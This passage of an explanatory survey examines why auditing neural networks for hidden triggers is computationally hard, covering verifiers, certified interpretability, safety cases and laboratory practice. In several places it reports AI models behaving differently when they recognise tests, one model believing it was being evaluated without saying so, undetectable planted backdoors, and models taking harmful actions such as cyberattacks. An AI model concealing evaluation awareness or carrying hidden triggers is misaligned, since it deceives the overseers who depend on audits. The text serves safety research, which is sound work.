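*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) finds that the complexity of probabilistic explanations can vary significantly with the distribution of inputs. It also considers replacing the true distribution with a fixed dataset, such as a sample of the training data. A fixed dataset makes a proposed circuit easy for an auditor to check, but a dataset of ordinary requests will probably omit the rare request that triggers the security flaw.

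Restricting the inputs does not make it any easier to find the smallest sufficient circuit, because the clique proof of hardness uses only one input.

### Fast methods that sometimes fail

An auditor could accept a method that usually works instead of one that always does. *Average-Case Complexity* distinguishes two kinds of fast but imperfect algorithm. An errorless algorithm may fail to answer on some inputs, but any answer it gives is right. A heuristic algorithm always answers but is wrong on some inputs. A verifier that stops at its time limit and reports "unknown" is errorless if its code has no bugs. A scanner that reports "no trigger found" whenever its search finds nothing is a heuristic.

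Replacing "unknown" with a guess turns the first kind into the second, but there is no general way to do the reverse, because a heuristic's "safe" verdict usually comes without a certificate.

*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) covers results that limit how well heuristics can do. One is the theorem that, unless P = NP, circuit discovery has no "rarely wrong" algorithm, meaning a fast algorithm whose number of errors on inputs of size $n$ never exceeds a fixed power of $n$.

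This is because anyone who could quickly check whether a fast tool errs on a given input could solve the problem exactly, by running the tool and reversing its answer whenever it errs. Recognizing the errors is therefore as hard as the original problem. But theorists have proved that a set with so few members of each size cannot be that hard unless P = NP.

The theorem counts a heuristic's errors among all possible inputs, and nearly all of those are networks that nobody will ever train. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. A heuristic could make far more errors than the theorem requires and still be right on every trained network, or it could be right on almost every setting and wrong on all the trained ones. The limit is real, but it doesn't answer the critic's question, which depends on which networks the heuristic gets wrong.

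The competition gives some evidence of what a fast heuristic misses. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that uses gradients to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with bounds on the neurons' values, without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 46% of the tasks in the main track and 99% of those in a benchmark of malware classifiers. But another benchmark contains counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient-based search. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

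Success on honestly trained networks also doesn't show that an audit method can detect deliberate concealment. Wurm notes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is some planted behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

### From MLPs to transformers

Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks, but the models auditors most want to examine are transformers. Hardness results generally carry over to any architecture that can implement the networks used in the proof. If every attention head in a transformer block outputs zero, the block reduces to its MLP and residual connection. A tool that worked quickly on every transformer would therefore have to work quickly on transformers that contain a clique network. *Unifying Formal Explanations* uses similar reasoning to state its results for every architecture at least as expressive as a feed-forward ReLU network.

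Many language models use smooth activation functions and rescale the values between layers, so a full hardness proof for one of these models has to account for both. Bournez and colleagues have given such a proof for verifying networks with two common smooth activation functions, but not for networks with attention.

Algorithms carry over to transformers less reliably, and those that depend on linearity do not work at all. A transformer is not linear even when its active neurons are fixed, because attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input and then applies an exponential function to the results.

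| Result for MLPs | Does it hold for transformers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard | Yes, if the design can imitate the MLP in the proof | A transformer block contains an MLP |
| One unsafe input proves that a network is unsafe | Yes, for prompts of limited length | One run checks it |
| About $\log_2 n$ tests find a quasi-minimal circuit | Yes | The search only runs the model |
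| $2^{\lvert H\rvert}$ runs test every deletion among the suspects $H$ | Yes | The search only runs the model |
| Linear programming can check each activation pattern | No | Attention is not linear |
| Verification is FPT in the number of unstable neurons | Not by the same proof | The proof needs a linear program for each pattern |

Verifiers can replace attention with linear bounds, as α,β-CROWN does, but loose bounds leave more cases to split. The competition's vision transformers were designed to be easier to verify, with only two or three layers, three attention heads and a simpler kind of normalization than usual. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) restricts its experiments to ReLU networks for the same reason. It says that other architectures will need further advances in verification, and that the discreteness of language may require substantial changes to the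 methods.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, make more progress by trying to prove only that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers representing a prompt change slightly. Earlier researchers had classified two heads in GPT-2 as detectors of repeated words. Allowing every number to change by up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence. Inspecting single inputs had not revealed this difference.

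The method scales poorly. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, it took about 45 minutes per example and certified 41% of cases, although a search found no counterexamples in 91%. It also doesn't always give a strict proof, because beyond the first layer the bounds rest partly on estimates from samples, which Zhang and colleagues enlarge by a safety factor.

The regions are also very small. By their calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with a different word or word fragment, so a certificate of that size covers only the auditor's original prompt.

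## What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, usually support the main claim. For the code-writing model, the main claim might be that customers can use its code without acquiring hidden security flaws. An audit of its neurons might support one of the narrower claims.

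### The argument from hardness

The hardness results appear to rule out a safety case based on verification. The argument has three premises:

1. To assure anyone that the model is safe, the developer must show that it contains no hazardous mechanism.
2. To show this, an auditor needs exact answers to queries that are coNP-hard or harder, such as whether any permitted request produces the flaw.
3. Unless P = NP, no fast method answers these queries correctly on every network.

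Assurance, the argument concludes, is out of reach.

The claim about fast methods is a theorem, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because the theorem concerns methods that must work on every network and the auditor has only one to assess. A program that always prints "safe" and a program that always prints "unsafe" are both fast, and one of them is right about that network. The auditor has to justify one of the two answers, and a worst-case theorem does not show that this is difficult for any particular network. Nobody has proved that trained networks are generally hard to audit, or that they are easy, so whoever makes the safety case still has to supply the justification.

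The theorems imply that, unless P = NP, a regulator cannot rely on a fast tool to give the right verdict on every network a developer might submit. A regulator could instead require developers to submit a short proof of safety with each network. These proofs would be quick to check, but if NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks would have no short proof, and the rule would exclude them.

A developer can also reject the other two premises. The verifier doesn't need to answer exactly if it is allowed to return an inconclusive result, or if the safety case makes a narrower claim. And instead of ruling out the mechanism, the developer can argue that it is improbable or could do little harm.

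### Verifiers that may give up

A sound verifier never certifies an unsafe network as safe. Hardness rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, but an incomplete verifier can stay sound and fast by sometimes returning "unknown".

Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both copy it, and its output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, and the developer wants to prove that it stays below 0.5. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron finds that both lie between 0 and 1, so it can only conclude that the output is at most 1, and it returns "unknown". If it splits the input range into three equal parts and checks each one separately, its upper bound on the output falls to a third, and the proof succeeds.

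Cutting takes much more computation as inputs are added. If the network has ten inputs and adds up ten such differences, the verifier has to cut each range into 21 parts, which makes about $1.7\times10^{13}$ boxes. A better verifier would detect that the two neurons in each pair always cancel. But unless P = NP, every fast, sound verifier fails to certify some safe networks.

If a verifier returns "unknown", a safety case has to treat the claim as unproven. If the verifier has no bugs, a regulator who approves only models with a proof will never approve one that breaks the stated property, but will reject some safe models. This gives developers a reason to build models the verifier can handle.

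### Claims about some inputs or most inputs

A developer can limit the claim to a stated set of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues do when they certify a circuit over a small region. The choice of set can change the result. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks which input variables an engineer can remove from a system without changing any of its decisions. One test case is a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible brightness levels. Eleven blocks are enough to recover every prediction on the 510 distinct held-out test images, but the tree needs 15 to do so on all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two inputs that differ only in that block and receive different predictions.

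Both numbers are correct, but an auditor who reported the smaller one without mentioning the 510 images would mislead the reader. Some of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like handwriting, and it would be reasonable to exclude them. The auditor would then have to justify independently which inputs are plausible and repeat the audit, because an input missing from a sample could still occur.

A claim that covers only some requests can be sufficient if the developer blocks the others. The flaw in the toy network requires all 40 details, so no request can trigger it if the interface rejects every request containing the seventh detail. The safety case then depends on the filter, which is far easier to check than a network. This works for forms with fixed fields, but a reliable filter for requests written in ordinary language may itself have to be a neural network.

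The developer might instead claim that the flaw is rare. By the sampling formula given earlier, 6.9 million tests without a failure give 99.9% confidence that the flaw appears on at most one request in a million. At that rate, the flaw could still appear a thousand times daily in a model that answers a billion requests a day. The formula also assumes that real requests resemble the tests, and this assumption fails if an attacker knows the trigger.

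It also fails if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, so a count of clean tests is weaker evidence when the model can tell that they are tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

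### Structure that the developer supplies

Simas could audit the digit classifier on 4.3 billion inputs because it is a decision tree. Its 121 leaves divide the inputs into boxes, each with a single prediction. A block matters if two boxes with different predictions overlap on every other block, so the auditor only has to compare 7,260 pairs of leaves rather than list the inputs. If the auditor instead receives the decisions as an arbitrary logic circuit, checking whether even one input variable can be removed without changing them is coNP-complete.

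Simas describes other kinds of structure with the same effect.

| What the developer supplies | What the auditor checks | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for each decision's score, as a sum of $R$ products with one factor per input | The factors for the removed inputs never vary | At most $Rn(b-1)$ comparisons for $n$ inputs with up to $b$ values each |
| A search for counterexamples, divided into linked groups of at most $w+1$ variables | Each group, passing the result to its neighbours | About $N\cdot b^{w+1}$ steps for a search problem of size $N$ with up to $b$ values per variable |
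| A proof that the order of the inputs does not matter | One input for each possible count of values | Polynomial in the number of inputs if $b$ is fixed |

An auditor could find the toy network's flaw from the network's symmetry alone. The hidden neuron adds up the 40 inputs with equal weights, so the output depends only on how many details are present. An auditor who knows this needs just 41 tests, one for each number of details from 0 to 40, and the test with all 40 present triggers the flaw.

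The running times leave out the work of finding the structure and confirming that it exists. If a developer wrongly claimed that the order of the inputs did not matter, the 41 tests could miss a trigger. In the toy network, the auditor can confirm the claim by checking that 40 weights are equal, but no comparably simple check exists for a trained language model. Simple structure can also limit what a model can do. The decision tree classified only 76.7% of the held-out images correctly, far below what neural networks achieve on handwritten digits.

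Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does this for the stand-in networks that many interpretability tools depend on. A stand-in imitates part of a language model using features that people can label, and the auditor reads those labels instead of the model's neurons. In the paper's main example, an auditor blocks a request after seeing features about growing a pathogen. When the wording of the request changes slightly, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

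They then computed a limit on how far the stand-ins for GPT-2 could depart from the model when words were replaced by synonyms. The limit grew in later layers, arguably until the labels meant little. Retraining one stand-in with a verifier's bounds as part of the training objective reduced the limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived the changes of wording. This is partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to wording. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so together they do not guarantee the auditor's final verdict.

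### Proofs built from an explanation

Knowing how a model works can also serve as supplied structure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The models do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that receives the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

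The most direct proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one uses the structure of a transformer with a single attention head. If the model is correct on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the original sequence, which can have four. For the sequence 50, 20, 10, 30, the simpler ones keep 50 as the largest number and 30 as the last, such as 50, 20, 20, 30 and 50, 10, 10, 30. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The shortest proofs consider only two numbers at a time and rely on a full explanation of how the model chooses what to copy.

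| Cases the proof considers | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | About $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| Up to three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without the regrouping step | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The regrouping step shows how understanding a model improves a proof. Suppose the model's margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms that depend on the same number. One term is 10 when the number is small and 0 when it is large, and the other does the opposite. The margin is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each term separately guarantees only a margin of 0. Moving the part of the second term that depends on the number into the first term lets the proof guarantee 10. The researchers need to know which terms depend on which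 numbers to see where regrouping will help.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the general scheme as a program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A wrong explanation weakens the bound but does not make it false, so the auditor does not have to trust whoever wrote the explanation. Rival explanations are also much less of a problem, because if two circuits explain the same behaviour, each gives a valid bound and the auditor can use the tighter one.

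A bound on average accuracy still does not exclude a rare trigger. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences on which the model could be wrong. To exclude a flaw that appears on one input in 1.1 trillion, a proof would have to be accurate to one part in 1.1 trillion, and the short proofs in these experiments were far less precise than that.

Larger models add the problem of accumulating error. Gross and colleagues found that approximating each of a model's matrices caused little error in practice, but a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude too pessimistic. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

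*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for each model. It starts from a crosscoder, a trained tool that describes the activity in many layers with one shared set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $t_l$ is the error it adds. With $K_l = 2$ and $t_l = 0.01$, the bound after 32 layers is about 43 million. In experiments on a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions between features helped. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10% before.

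### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that safety cases include a quantitative guarantee. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, so the hardness of exact verification does not rule out the proposal.

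A guarantee about effects may not require looking inside the network. The developer of the code-writing model could require it to supply a formal proof that each program it writes has no flaw of a specified kind. A small, well-tested checker would reject any program whose proof failed. A hidden trigger could stop the model from producing acceptable code, but the checker would still reject any program with such a flaw. The world model would be the definition of a programming language, which people already know how to write down.

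Critics doubt that this extends to the harms people worry about most. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out what could go wrong. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that it is unlikely to give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a proponent, describes these two critiques as the most substantive.

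Another proponent, commenting on Dickson's post, accepted most of its specific points but drew a different conclusion, expecting both more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, and now write long computer-checked proofs, including the one for Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. This makes it more realistic to ask a model for a proof with each program, but it does little to answer Hatfield-Dodds, whose doubt is about the world model. That doubt has little force when the specification is about a program's behaviour under the rules of its language, but much more when the harm is helping someone plan an attack, because nobody has precisely specified which answers would help.

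### Laboratory practice

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the form of a safety case. It has eight main claims about misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. One of them, supported by four narrower claims, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

| Source of evidence | How unlikely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
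| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims, so it depends on how they combine. If four tests each miss a problem 30% of the time and their misses are independent, all four miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as a trigger that none of them includes, the combined miss rate is still 30%.

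A hidden trigger falls under a different claim, that the expected harm from unknown, severe, *context-dependent* misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that safeguards such as monitoring, isolated computing environments and reviews of code changes are likely to mitigate any catastrophic harm. It does not claim that such misalignment is absent, and so rejects the premise that assurance requires excluding every hazardous mechanism. The report's limitations include the possibility that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

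An internal audit can support such a case without being exact. If a developer estimates a 10% chance of a hazardous mechanism before an audit that would find one 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2.2%. The 80% is the weak point because researchers can measure it only on mechanisms they know about, usually ones they have planted. In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents using their text-translation tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it.

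Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that examining individual neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that have been trained further, although neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead, so behavioural tests alone could make such a removal look successful. Methods that work on planted mechanisms may not work on ones that arise in ordinary training or that an attacker has carefully concealed. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as one methodology among many and list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks.

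Laboratories have also moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work aimed directly at safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on research likely to help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models have taken harmful actions, such as cyberattacks on real systems.

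Lindsey says the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Monitoring is easier than ruling out a mechanism, because a monitor examines each request as the model processes it and does not have to find the trigger in advance. It can catch a flaw that no feasible search would have found, but only if it can distinguish the mechanism's activity from the model's other activity.
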